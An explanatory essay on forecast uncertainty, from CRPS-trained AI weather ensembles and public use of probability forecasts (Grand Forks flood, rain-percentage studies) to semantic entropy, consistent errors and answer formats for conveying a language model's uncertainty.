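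Smoothing affects the least predictable features most. Subich and colleagues tracked one such feature, temperature patterns about 400 km across, while training a version of GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. The model smoothed the patterns out early in training, then partly restored them as it got better at predicting them. When the researchers trained it on longer forecasts, it smoothed the later days of the forecast more.

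Blurring is a practical problem because the most dangerous weather is often local and extreme. Three and a half days before Storm Eunice in February 2022, GraphCast's forecast included the storm, but its winds were too weak and spread too smoothly. People who relied on it for wind warnings would have underestimated the danger.

### Scoring the whole set of members

An alternative is to score all the members together. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this, and Lang and colleagues give it in this form:

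CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|

M is the number of members, xⱼ and xₖ are the forecasts of individual members, and y is the outcome. The first part is the average distance between the members and the outcome. The second part is half the average distance between one member and another. A lower score is better, so the first part rewards members for being close to the outcome and the second rewards them for differing from one another. If all the members are identical, the second part is zero and the score is their distance from the outcome.

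The table gives the scores for four possible ensembles in the snow example. The last column averages the scores over the three outcomes, weighted by their chances of 60%, 10% and 30%.

| Forecast from 50 members | No snow falls | 4 cm falls | 22 cm falls | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All show 22 cm | 22.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| All show 7 cm | 7.0 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| All show no snow | 0.0 | 4.0 | 22.0 | 7.0 |
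| 30 show none, 5 show 4 cm, 15 show 22 cm | 2.3 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 4.7 |

The varied ensemble never gets a perfect score, and on most days the forecast of no snow scores better. The ensemble still has the better average score because it is never completely wrong. CRPS is a proper scoring rule, so no forecast has a better expected score than one that matches the true probabilities.

Lang and colleagues used this score to train AIFS-CRPS, an ensemble version of ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The model takes in random noise along with the current weather, and different noise produces a different member. For each date in the training data, the model made two or four forecasts, depending on the version, and the training program scored them together against the weather that followed. Each date had only one real outcome, so the model had to learn the range of possible outcomes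 from many dates with similar weather.

Plain CRPS is biased for such small ensembles. A standard correction removes the bias, but if every member except one matches the outcome exactly, the last member can forecast any amount of snow without affecting the score. Lang and colleagues fixed this by combining 95% of the corrected score with 5% of plain CRPS.

By day ten, forecasts from the version of AIFS trained on squared error had lost much of their fine detail, while the ensemble members trained on CRPS had no visible blurring. The models have largely the same design, apart from the random noise, so the training score is probably the main reason for the difference. Adding noise alone would not have prevented the blurring, because a model trained on squared error does best by ignoring the noise and forecasting the average.

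The new ensemble typically scored 5–20% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which also has 50 members, for temperature, wind and pressure patterns above the surface. It did worse in the stratosphere. Although it was trained on a proper score, it was not perfectly calibrated. Its spread was too wide for some quantities outside the tropics, and its rainfall forecasts were worse than ECMWF's after about eight days, probably because their spread was too narrow.

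*Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025) tested the effect of giving a model less credit during training for spread among ensemble members. The test used Lorenz '96, a simple set of equations that behaves somewhat like the atmosphere. With less credit for spread, the members became more alike and the forecasts became less accurate, by a measure of error that spread doesn't directly affect. The paper's explanation is that keeping the members apart stops the model from fitting its training data too closely.

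CRPS normally scores each place separately, so a member could have a sensible amount of snow in every town and still form a map that makes no physical sense. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes another model trained on CRPS, addresses this worry by examining one member of a 60-day forecast and finding no blurring. This is weak evidence because it is a single forecast judged by eye. In early tests of AIFS-CRPS, some maps developed unrealistic wiggles at long range, and the developers had to change the model's design to remove them.

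### Sharp forecasts can still be overconfident

A forecast's sharpness does not determine whether it is misleading, and Subich and colleagues argue that a single forecast can be sharp too. To produce one with realistic detail, they split squared error into two parts. One measures whether the forecast's patterns are as strong as those in the real weather, and the other measures whether they are in the right places. They then changed the formula so that a model could no longer improve the second part by weakening its storms.

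Further training with the new formula made GraphCast's forecasts sharper. The smallest features it could represent realistically shrank from 1,250 km to 160 km across, and it predicted Storm Eunice's strength more accurately. Yet it still gave one forecast at a time. A predicted storm with realistic winds in the wrong place is useful to a forecaster who knows its position is uncertain, but it could mislead someone who takes the map literally.

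Subich and colleagues cite a project that separately trained 29 versions of a model and ran each from perturbed starting conditions. The individual forecasts were too smooth, but the ensemble as a whole was well calibrated. A reader therefore can't judge how certain a forecast is by how detailed it looks, and has to compare it with the ensemble's other forecasts.

### From supplement to main product

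ECMWF and the US weather service began running ensembles operationally in 1992 (Mylne and Roberts, 2022, *Bringing ensembles to the heart of Met Office operations*). *Classification of Use Cases for Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (Mylne, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes how weather services spent the next three decades using ensembles mainly to supplement a more detailed single run. Fifty runs take about fifty times as much computing as one, so the ensemble runs had to use a coarser grid. Forecasters could reasonably treat the single run as the real forecast and the ensemble as a check on it.

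This reason disappeared at ECMWF on June 27, 2023, when an upgrade reduced the ensemble's grid spacing from 18 km to 9 km, matching the single run (Lang, Schepers and Rodwell, 2023, *IFS upgrade brings many improvements and unifies medium-range resolutions*). ECMWF called the single run the high-resolution forecast, or HRES, but it was now no more detailed than any other member. It was also nearly the same as the ensemble's control run, and ECMWF made the two identical in November 2024.

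On May 12, 2026, ECMWF stopped running the same forecast twice. It dropped the HRES name, and the remaining run is now just the ensemble's control. Much else stayed in place:

- ECMWF still produces a single unperturbed run. Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026), in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, specify that its resolution and forecast steps did not change.
- Users still get that run before the rest of the ensemble, under the arrangement in ECMWF's *Plans for high-resolution forecast (HRES) and ensemble forecast (ENS) control run*.
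- ECMWF kept AIFS Single, an AI model that gives one forecast, and upgraded it the same day. It also upgraded the AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, which has 50 perturbed members and a control.

ECMWF (2026) stopped running four experimental AI models, including GraphCast. It also replaced the CRPS-based formula behind the first version of AIFS ENS with one that works at several spatial scales.

Users can still get a single figure from ECMWF, and can get it sooner than the probabilities. The change mostly affects the status of the single run, which used to be called the "high-resolution forecast" and is now called the "control". The old name suggested that the run was better than the ensemble, although its resolution had been no higher since 2023, while the new name identifies it as one member among many.

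### The Met Office and its app

Mylne and Roberts wrote in 2022 that ensembles would become the Met Office's core system, with higher-resolution single runs used only for experiments. In 2025, Mylne said the UK ensemble would become the country's main model in 2026, with its grid spacing reduced from 2.2 km to 1.5 km. The Met Office's *Using our models to forecast weather* describes the organisation as the first national weather service to move to fully ensemble-based forecasting, both globally and regionally.

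Single runs were still in use in early 2026. In January, the Met Office upgraded its single-run global and UK models along with its ensembles, according to its *Changes & Updates*. Its *Parallel Suite 47 (PS47) overview* reports that the same upgrades extended the global ensemble from 7 days to 10.

In 2024, the Met Office switched the public forecasts on its website and app to a system that combines ensembles with other high-resolution models. According to Mylne, the UK ensemble is now that system's only input for forecasts between 12 hours and four and a half days ahead. But the Met Office didn't change how the forecasts look, and it told users that most of them wouldn't "see" anything different.

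The Met Office app shows the ensemble mainly through the chance of rain. Its store listing includes a "probability of precipitation" alongside an actual and a "feels like" temperature. The Met Office relaunched the app in January 2026 and has since added features including maps, pollen forecasts and tide times, but its account of the updates doesn't mention temperature ranges. The data it supplies to other businesses is more informative. For wind speed, it includes 15 percentiles, from the 5th, which the wind has a 5% chance of staying below, to the 95th.

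Even a percentage needs a careful definition. For forecasts 8 to 14 days ahead, the Met Office now bases the daily chance of rain on how much of the day is likely to be wet. It chose this method partly because a single shower could otherwise produce a 100% chance of rain for the whole day.

The Met Office says it will keep giving the public a single forecast, although its review of 25 years of research concluded in 2026 that people can understand probabilities. It expects the ensemble to improve that forecast by giving a better estimate of the most likely outcome. In the snow example, the most likely outcome is no snow, so a forecast showing only the most likely outcome would leave out a 30% chance of 22 cm.

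## How the public uses single-figure and uncertain forecasts

The Met Office's decision to keep giving the public a single forecast fits a common belief among weather forecasters that people want one number and can't use probabilities. In *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, a review of the research for the Met Office, Mylne (2023) notes that conversations on the subject often start by treating this as a known fact. Researchers have tested the belief by asking people what they want, quizzing them on what forecasts mean, and watching what they decide when money depends on it. The results differ considerably between these methods.

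### What people say they want

The best-known survey, published by Morss and colleagues in 2008, covered 1,520 members of the US public. Mylne reports that about 70% of respondents preferred a forecast that included uncertainty or were willing to receive one, while only 7% preferred a single figure. The 70% overstates demand because it includes people who were merely willing to receive such a forecast, but the 7% suggests that the public doesn't insist on one number.

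Morss and colleagues also found that when a forecast gave a single temperature, the vast majority of respondents expected the actual temperature to fall within a range around it. Joslyn and Savelli found the same in 2010. So when a forecast leaves out the uncertainty, readers still assume there is some, but they have to guess how large it is.

When the Met Office asks its users what they want, they usually ask for forecasts that are more accurate and quicker to take in. Mylne points out that users may not ask for information about uncertainty because they don't know what is possible. So in 2014 the Met Office hired a company called Navigator to show people mock-ups in four focus groups of seven and 60 individual interviews. People liked a weather symbol with a percentage and the words "chance of". Graphs that fanned out into the future confused some of them. Some also felt that a probability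 like 73% suggested too much precision.

### The Grand Forks flood

Readers who have to guess how uncertain a forecast is may greatly underestimate the uncertainty. In April 1997, the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. The US National Weather Service had been predicting a record flood since February, with a crest (the river's highest level) of 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet if a normal amount fell.

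The 49-foot figure was roughly a midpoint. According to the National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, part of its review of the disaster, the river reached or passed the outlook's higher figure in 6 of the 12 years between 1980 and 1997 that had such outlooks. Anyone who knew this record would have given the river about an even chance of going above 49 feet.

| Date in 1997 | Level at East Grand Forks |
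|---|---|
| February 28 | Outlook of 49 feet (the higher figure) |
| March | Outlook of 49 feet again |
| April 5–6 | A blizzard hits, and the service keeps citing 49 feet |
| April 14 | First full forecast, 50 feet |
| April 18, evening | Forecast of 54 feet |
| Actual crest | 54.35 feet |

The figure for the actual crest comes from the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*. MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) reports that the flood drove most of the two cities' 60,000 people from their homes, and that some of them spray-painted comments about the 49-foot forecast on the ruins. The National Weather Service's *North Central US Flooding Red River Basin April 1997* (1998) estimates that damage along the whole US part of the river came to about $4 billion.

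The policy researcher Roger Pielke interviewed local decision makers that May. *El Niño Policy Issues*, a page of the online textbook Oceanography in the 21st Century, quotes his findings at length. Some officials had read the two figures as a range and expected the river to crest between 47.5 and 49 feet. Some thought 49 feet was the most the river could reach, and on April 8 the *Grand Forks Herald* also called it a maximum. Others expected exactly 49 feet. Still others allowed for error, by amounts ranging from one foot to six. The outlook gave no margin of error that they could check their assumptions against.

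Past flood predictions had been off by about 10%, or roughly five feet at this height. The National Research Council's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (2006) cites Pielke's conclusion that the actual crest was within the expected error for such a forecast. The service could have published that error with the outlook but didn't.

According to the service's own review, many users developed a "false sense of precision", even though its staff had generally added verbal warnings about uncertainty. One reason was that people heard the same number for more than six weeks, including the week after the blizzard, when they expected it to rise, and took the repetition as a sign of confidence. Another was that the forecast reassured people, even though it was for a record flood. At 49 feet, it was only 0.2 feet above the 1979 record, which the city had survived, and the city had also held back a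 high river in 1996 without damage.

The later forecasts caused a different problem. The service raised its figure by half a foot to a foot at a time, and each time the crews planned to add "just one more foot" to the emergency levees. By the time the forecast reached 54 feet, it was too late to move people and equipment to protect key buildings or higher neighborhoods.

Better communication might not have saved the city. Ken Vein, the city engineer, said that most of it could have been protected if officials had known the final crest in advance. But a March forecast that stated its uncertainty would have given a range reaching to about 54 feet, and the city would have had to decide whether to pay for five more feet of levee against a flood that might not come. The National Research Council says only that a probabilistic forecast "may have led to better flood management decisions". The service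 also had trouble estimating the river's height from its flow at levels never before recorded. *Caveant admonitus ("Let the forewarned beware")*, a later study of the disaster, identifies breakdowns at every stage, from collecting data to acting on the warnings.

Afterwards, people disagreed about what kind of forecast they would have preferred. Some wanted a single best estimate, and some wanted several levels with the probability of exceeding each. Some wanted a range but said they would use only its highest value. Others wanted a range only if it was narrow, such as two feet wide. Past errors had been about five feet, so a range of 48 to 50 feet would also have been falsely precise and no better a guide than the single figure of 49.

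### What people think a percentage means

A percentage avoids the choice between a single figure and a range, but many people can't define one correctly. A "30% chance of rain" means that it rains on 3 out of 10 occasions when forecasters say this about a particular place and period. Common mistakes are to think that it will rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the time, or that 30% of meteorologists expect rain. Mylne reproduces a summary by Stephens and colleagues (2019) of how many people chose the right definition in earlier studies:

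| People asked | Share who chose the right definition |
|---|---|
| US public (Morss and colleagues) | about 19% |
| A small sample of Oregon residents | 39% |
| New York residents | about 65% |
| Australian public | 79% |
| Australian weather forecasters | 55% |

Oddly, the Australian forecasters did worse than the Australian public, though some of the forecasters didn't issue probability forecasts. The question may partly test whether people recognize an awkward definition, as Juanchich and Sirota argued in 2019. When they offered "X% of simulations predict rain in the forecast area" as the right answer, the vast majority of people chose it.

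People seem to understand what a 30% chance is but are unsure what event it applies to, as Murphy and colleagues concluded in 1980. Forecasters can prevent some of this confusion with better wording. Joslyn and colleagues found in 2009 that significantly fewer people misinterpreted the forecast when it also gave the chance of no rain. Someone who reads "30% chance of rain, 70% chance of no rain" has less reason to think it will rain for 30% of the day.

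Familiarity with rain percentages helps people understand them less than one might expect. New Yorkers, who have had these forecasts since 1965, understood them much better than people in four European cities. But among the European cities, understanding was only weakly related to how long people had been seeing such forecasts.

Verbal forecasts are no easier to understand. Someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% will probably take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%, because a hurricane is more serious. The systematic review *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (Ripberger et al., 2022) therefore recommends putting a number next to every such phrase, as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% chance)".

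### Decisions with money at stake

People may be able to use a probability without being able to define it. To find out, researchers give some participants a single figure and others information about its uncertainty, then compare their decisions. Many of these experiments use a simple rule. If protection costs C, and going without it costs L when the bad weather arrives, then protection pays on average when

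probability of the bad weather > C / L

If salting a road costs £1,000 and an untreated icy road costs £5,000, the crew should salt it whenever the chance of ice is above 20%.

In an early experiment described by Mylne, students at Penn State University acted as road managers for a study by Roulston and colleagues. Everyone saw the same temperature forecasts and knew what salting cost and what they would lose if an unsalted road froze. One group knew only the forecast's average error. Another group learned how uncertain each day's forecast was, and they made more money, with earnings that varied less from day to day. A further group also saw the probability of freezing. They could have used the rule above to make the best choice every time, but few came close, and they did no better than those who saw only the daily uncertainty.

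Roulston and Kaplan (2009) gave 153 University of Exeter students simpler choices. In one round, students could bet that Monday's midday temperature would be below 7°C or that Wednesday's would be below 6°C, earning 50 pence if they were right. Students who saw only single temperatures picked the more likely option 68.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for those who also saw ranges.

Most of the difference came from questions where the uncertainty mattered. For example, if both days' forecasts are two degrees above the temperature in the bet, the single figures give no reason to prefer either day. But if Wednesday's range is much wider, Wednesday is the better bet because a large error is more likely. In a similar experiment by Marimo and colleagues (2015), students with single figures did slightly better on the questions where uncertainty didn't matter. The extra information may have confused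 a few people, but it helped overall.

Students may be unusually comfortable with numbers, so the Met Office and its partners released an online game in which players ran an ice cream business. More than 8,000 people played. They made better decisions when the chance of rain was given as a percentage than when it was shown as a weather symbol or rated "high", "medium" or "low". Players who saw only the symbol overestimated the chance of rain on average. The most complex temperature forecast led to the best decisions. The sample was much broader than a university class, but people who choose to play a forecasting game are probably more interested in forecasts than most people.

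Many people in Grand Forks were complacent, but people who see only a single figure can also be too cautious. Ramos and colleagues (2013) had visitors to a geophysics conference play a game in which they decided whether to flood farmland to protect a city. Players who saw only a best estimate of the river's level tended to be too cautious and wasted money on compensating farmers. People given only a single figure have to judge the risk for themselves, and they can overestimate or underestimate it.

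### Trust after a false alarm

Some forecasters worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. But people may also stop listening to firm warnings after too many false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this with another road-salting task. Over many simulated nights, participants saw a forecast low temperature and advice on whether to salt the roads. They then decided whether to pay for salt or risk leaving the roads untreated, and rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale.

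Participants were moderately less likely to follow advice that gave more false alarms, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. In one condition, nine additional false alarms meant that 38 of the 56 recommendations to salt were unnecessary. Warnings worked best when they also gave the probability of freezing.

Good advice could easily produce a 68% rate of false alarms. If salting a road costs a fifth as much as leaving it icy, a manager should salt even when there is only a 30% chance of ice, and on 70% of those nights the salt will turn out to be unnecessary. Each unnecessary salting looks like a mistake to people who hear only "salt the roads". Also hearing "30% chance of freezing" lets them see that most nights with that forecast should stay above freezing.

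Blastland and colleagues (2020), whom Mylne also cites, discuss similar evidence from experiments on covid-19 tests. Telling people how uncertain a test result was didn't seem to make them trust the information less, and they made better decisions about whether to isolate after a negative result.

### What the reviews leave open

Ripberger and colleagues identified 327 relevant studies and concluded that average people can understand and use probabilities if forecasters present them carefully, and that probabilities then generally improve decisions. Mylne added studies that the Met Office had run or commissioned and reached the same conclusion. Mylne and Roberts (2024), in *People don't understand probabilities*, call the finding "overwhelming and consistent".

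Mylne's paper relies heavily on the earlier review, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. Mylne's job at the Met Office was also to get more use out of ensemble forecasts, and the paper openly argues for giving the public more of this information. Still, a wide range of experiments supports the same conclusion, and it would take a lot of contrary evidence to show that people can't use probabilities at all.

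The condition about presentation matters more because researchers are less sure what good presentation is. It is unclear whether "30%" or "3 in 10" works better, and studies of maps and other graphics cover such different hazards that their results are hard to combine. People also judge the same forecast as more accurate when it is worded as "70% chance of sun" than as "30% chance of rain", and a moderate risk concerns them more when forecasters have raised it from low than when they have lowered it from high.

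The results are also averages. Mylne acknowledges that probabilities may confuse a few people, but argues that withholding them from everyone else for that reason would be perverse.

### The Weather Channel's extra rain

A reader who understands percentages still needs accurate ones to make good decisions. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 forecasts from the US television channel and website with rainfall records from 42 places over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

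On average, the channel gave a 23% chance of rain for the same day, and it rained 18% of the time. The gap was wider from April to September, at nearly nine percentage points. Most same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, so the channel overstated the chance of rain mainly when it forecast low probabilities.

The channel may have exaggerated small chances of rain to avoid complaints. People are likely to blame the forecaster if they get soaked after a dry forecast, but may hardly notice if they carry an umbrella for nothing. Bickel and Kim found that the channel's human forecasters introduced much of the bias, which is consistent with this explanation.

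However, Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with one of the channel's meteorologists, give a more mundane explanation and don't mention complaints. The forecasters could change the probabilities only by editing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest changes to the numbers that would fit the new description. The program counted any probability up to 29% as dry, so it seems to have treated a 5% chance and a 20% chance as nearly the same. Audience pressure might explain why nobody fixed this, but the study doesn't show that it did.

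The forecasts for seven to nine days ahead, which people rarely edited, had a different fault. Among nearly 17,000 forecasts for eight days ahead, the computer gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Such confidence isn't justified that far ahead. At nine days, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time, regardless of the forecast probability. For both eight and nine days ahead, users would have done better to ignore the forecast and assume the average chance of rain.

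Hardly anyone could have noticed these faults from experience, because people can't tell from a few dry days that a 20% forecast was too high. A wrong single figure is much easier to catch. Providers of probabilities can therefore make more errors without being noticed, whether or not they take advantage of this, which makes published checks like Bickel and Kim's more important.

### Graphics that mislead

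Graphics that show uncertainty can also be misunderstood. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone on its maps to show where the center of a storm will probably go. The cone widens because the forecast becomes less certain, but people can think it shows the storm growing. They can also mistake the cone for the whole area in danger, although a storm can do serious damage well outside it.

Forecasters can instead draw many possible tracks, one for each simulation. According to Ripberger and colleagues, these plots make people more aware of unlikely outcomes but may distract some of them from the outcome forecasters consider most likely. This is probably because every line looks like a forecast. A reader whose town lies under one of 30 lines may worry about that line and overlook the other 29.

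A simpler graphic can provoke a stronger reaction without being more informative. *Designing Environmental Uncertainty Information for Experts and Non-Experts* (Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of tornado maps by Ash and colleagues (2014), in which a plain outline of the warning area caused the most fear and protective action overall. Maps shaded by probability caused a stronger reaction in the places at highest risk, where it is most useful.

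Mulder and colleagues then tested whether experts and non-experts read the same graphics differently. The 79 experts were academics and forecasters, and the 59 non-experts were members of the public and people who use forecasts at work. Participants imagined shipping vegetables across a frozen strait. They could send a small ship for £1,000, which could break ice up to one meter thick, or a large ship for £5,000, which could break ice up to five meters thick. If they sent the small ship and the ice was too thick, they lost another £8,000 in spoiled vegetables.

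The forecasts gave a 30%, 50% or 70% chance that the ice would be thicker than one meter. Participants saw each forecast in words, as a set of lines from ten simulations, as shaded bands, and as a box plot, which marks the middle and outer parts of a range. The format didn't consistently affect which ship they chose, but it did affect how much uncertainty they perceived. The shaded bands led to the highest average estimates of the ice's thickness.

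Experts saw significantly more uncertainty than non-experts did. A forecaster who checks a graphic by eye may therefore overestimate how much uncertainty the public will see in it.

The study is weaker evidence that experts make better decisions. Experts chose the economically rational ship in an average of 1.81 cases out of 3, compared with 1.67 for non-experts and 1.5 expected from random guessing. The scoring is also questionable. If the probability of thick ice is p, the small ship costs an average of £1,000 + £8,000 × p, which equals the large ship's £5,000 when p is 50%. The researchers put the break-even point at 56%, so they counted choosing the large ship as a mistake when the forecast was 50%, although the two choices were equally good.

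### Probabilities in everyday use

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts through a dialogue between scientists* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) describes how Germany's national weather service has tried giving probabilities to people who depend on forecasts at work. They included emergency managers, road workers and electricity grid operators, some of whom hadn't asked for probabilities or had said they preferred a single forecast.

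One official warning can't suit everybody, because people start preparing at different probabilities. In an earlier survey of emergency managers, about 30% said they would start preparing for a storm when its probability reached 50%, and about 35% said 70%. A simple warning issued at 60% would be too late for the first group and too early for the second.

Fundel and colleagues tracked which forecasts the emergency managers opened, because what people say they prefer may not match what they use, a mismatch they also saw among the road workers. They conclude that users need to try probabilities in their daily work before they can appreciate them. That is a reasonable lesson from three projects, but the projects also involved training, workshops or specially designed displays, so it isn't clear how much repeated use alone would help. The weak effect of long exposure in the four European cities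 suggests it might not help much.

Unlike an emergency manager, a person checking a weather app may have no particular decision to make, and on most days they want the forecast at a glance. Mylne therefore suggests keeping the main forecast simple and letting people open a more detailed layer. It is unclear whether they would open it. In an experiment by Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn (2009), cited by Mulder and colleagues, 85% of participants who had a single forecast chose to use information about its uncertainty as well, but those participants had to decide whether to protect a road from ice.

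## Answer formats that show a range of possibilities

An assistant could show its uncertainty much as a weather ensemble does, by answering a question many times and showing how much the answers vary. This is easy with language models because they choose each word partly at random, so their answers to the same question can differ. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, and anyone who saw all three would have known not to rely on any of them.

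### How far the comparison with weather holds

A weather ensemble's starting points vary in line with the likely errors in the observations. The variety in a language model's answers depends instead on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model produces a less likely word. Nobody sets the temperature to match the gaps in the model's evidence, so the spread of its answers has no fixed relationship to how strong that evidence is.

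The answers also come from the same weights, the internal settings that training adjusts, so they share any errors the model learned. If most of its training text gave the wrong date for the village mill, the model may give that date every time.

Weather ensembles have a milder version of this problem, since a flaw in the model's equations affects every member. But forecasters see the actual weather within days, so they can find such flaws and correct for them. Developers seldom learn whether an assistant's answer was right. Someone who asks how long a planning decision will take finds out months later and has no reason to report it. Developers can test a model on questions with known answers, but a correction that works for those questions may not work for the ones users ask.

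### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed a well-known way to turn the variety among a model's answers into a score, which they call semantic entropy. As they describe it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), the method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. The researchers usually used ten answers.
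2. Group the answers by meaning. Another language model checks whether two answers imply each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into the same group.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the sum covers all the groups. The score is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.3 if all ten differ.

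Suppose a model answers the mill question ten times, giving 1823 four times, 1826 three times, 1821 twice and 1817 once. The semantic entropy is 1.28. If we group the answers by decade, nine fall in the 1820s and one in the 1810s, and the entropy drops to 0.33. The answers are inconsistent about the year but fairly consistent about the decade, a pattern that methods for automatically coarsening answers can use.

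The standard method doesn't compare different levels of detail, and it can treat a difference in detail as uncertainty. When the researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers were "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year, but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a likely error, although the answers were compatible.

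Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer had the higher semantic entropy about 79% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Three alternative methods reached 69–70%. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now old. The researchers say the method detects only arbitrary errors, which change from one answer to the next, and doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

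### When the answers agree and are wrong

Consistent errors are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a model's main answer to each question with 15 randomly sampled answers, to separate errors the model repeated every time from errors that varied. For the varying errors, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 82–92% of the time. For the repeated errors, it was higher only 36–54% of the time, no better than guessing. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. As models improve, asking again may therefore reveal a smaller share of their mistakes.

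Preference training can also make a model's answers agree more often without improving the evidence behind them. In the earlier mill example, the most strongly trained model answered "1823" 93% of the time. If a user asked it ten times, there would be about a 50% chance that every answer was "1823", even though that year is only 30% likely to be right.

Liu (2026) measured this loss of variety in *The Alignment Tax*. On 40% of 790 questions about common misconceptions, all ten of a trained model's answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy is zero for these questions, so it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Liu also found that all ten of Qwen3-14B's answers matched on 1.0% of questions after pretraining alone and on 28.5% after the later training.

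That comparison covers all the later training at once, so Liu also tested a family of models with a version from each stage. The share of questions with ten matching answers was 0.0% after pretraining, 1.5% after training on example answers, and 4.0% after direct preference optimization. Another family that went through preference training ended at only 0.5%. The effect depends heavily on how developers train a model, and Liu tested only fairly small models. Some loss of variety is desirable, because a model with strong evidence for an answer should repeat it.

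A user could ask several models instead. Tan and colleagues found that different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. They also found that information from a second model's internal activity made repeated errors easier to detect, though ordinary users can't see that activity.

Other researchers report much more overlap in models' errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) used multiple-choice questions and found that when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree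 when both were wrong.

Much of this conflict probably comes from how the researchers counted. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, so two models that are both wrong can easily pick the same one. The Colombian figure also covers only models that got the question wrong, while Tan's 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's repeated errors, including those on questions that Llama got right. A second model is probably a better check on an open question, like the date of a mill, than the Colombian results suggest.

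The evidence is less encouraging for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. The human figure may also come from quite different questions. Still, when three assistants agree on how long a planning decision will take, their answers are not independent.

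### One question in five formats

Suppose a homeowner asks how long the council will take to decide on an application to extend a house. The assistant has reliable records of 100 similar applications. The council decided 60 of them in 7 to 9 weeks. Another 30 took 10 to 16 weeks because the council asked for new drawings, and the last 10 took 17 to 30 weeks because they went to a committee. The assistant could answer in any of these ways:

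| Format | Answer |
|---|---|
| Range with a probability | "There's a 90% chance that the decision will take 7 to 16 weeks." |
| Best guess plus a range | "Most likely about 8 weeks, with a 90% chance of 7 to 16." |
| Named scenarios | "7 to 9 weeks if the drawings are fine, 10 to 16 if the council wants new ones, and 17 to 30 if it goes to a committee." |
| Sampled answers side by side | "8 weeks." "9 weeks." "8 weeks." |
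| Coarse answer plus what would narrow it | "Probably within four months. Ask the planning officer whether the council is likely to want new drawings." |

The range is short and easy to check later, but it doesn't show that most decisions come near its lower end, so a homeowner might assume that the middle, between 11 and 12 weeks, is the most likely time. The range is falsely precise if it is too narrow, as models' ranges usually are. For example, "a 90% chance of 7 to 9 weeks" would be right only 60% of the time. The probability can also be too precise. If the assistant had records of only ten applications, they could not support a figure as exact as "an 87% chance".

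Adding a best guess tells the homeowner what is most likely, but they may remember only "8 weeks", as some people in Grand Forks remembered only 49 feet. A builder who arrived at the end of the ninth week would be too early 40% of the time. The guess can also be falsely precise, such as "8.4 weeks".

Scenarios are most useful to someone who knows which one applies, such as a homeowner whose drawings are incomplete. They take longer to read, and without probabilities they can look equally likely, though here one covers 60% of cases and another 10%. The assistant may also invent causes to explain them. If the records gave only dates, it would have no evidence that committees caused the longest delays, but the scenario would still look like careful analysis.

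With sampled answers, the homeowner has to combine them, and a few answers can easily miss an important possibility. Even if the model's answers matched the council's records perfectly, three of them would all fall between 7 and 9 weeks about 22% of the time and would leave out the slowest group 73% of the time. An ensemble of 50 would almost always include that group. Each answer is also an exact figure, and agreement among them can look like independent confirmation when the model is only repeating an official target.

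The coarse answer is the easiest to read and gives the homeowner something to do next. But it omits the most likely time, so it is little help to someone who has to book a builder today. "Within four months" will be wrong about one time in ten. The advice to phone the planning officer could also be falsely precise, if it implied that the call would provide a firm date when the officer doesn't know it either.

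For most people, a best guess plus a range seems the best default, because it gives them a figure to plan around and a warning not to depend on it. The assistant can add a sentence about what would narrow the range.

### What people do with several answers

Researchers have tested some of these formats on users, though mostly with factual questions. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants then read one, two or three passages that ChatGPT had written and the researchers had edited. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Participants thought less of the AI's abilities when the passages disagreed.

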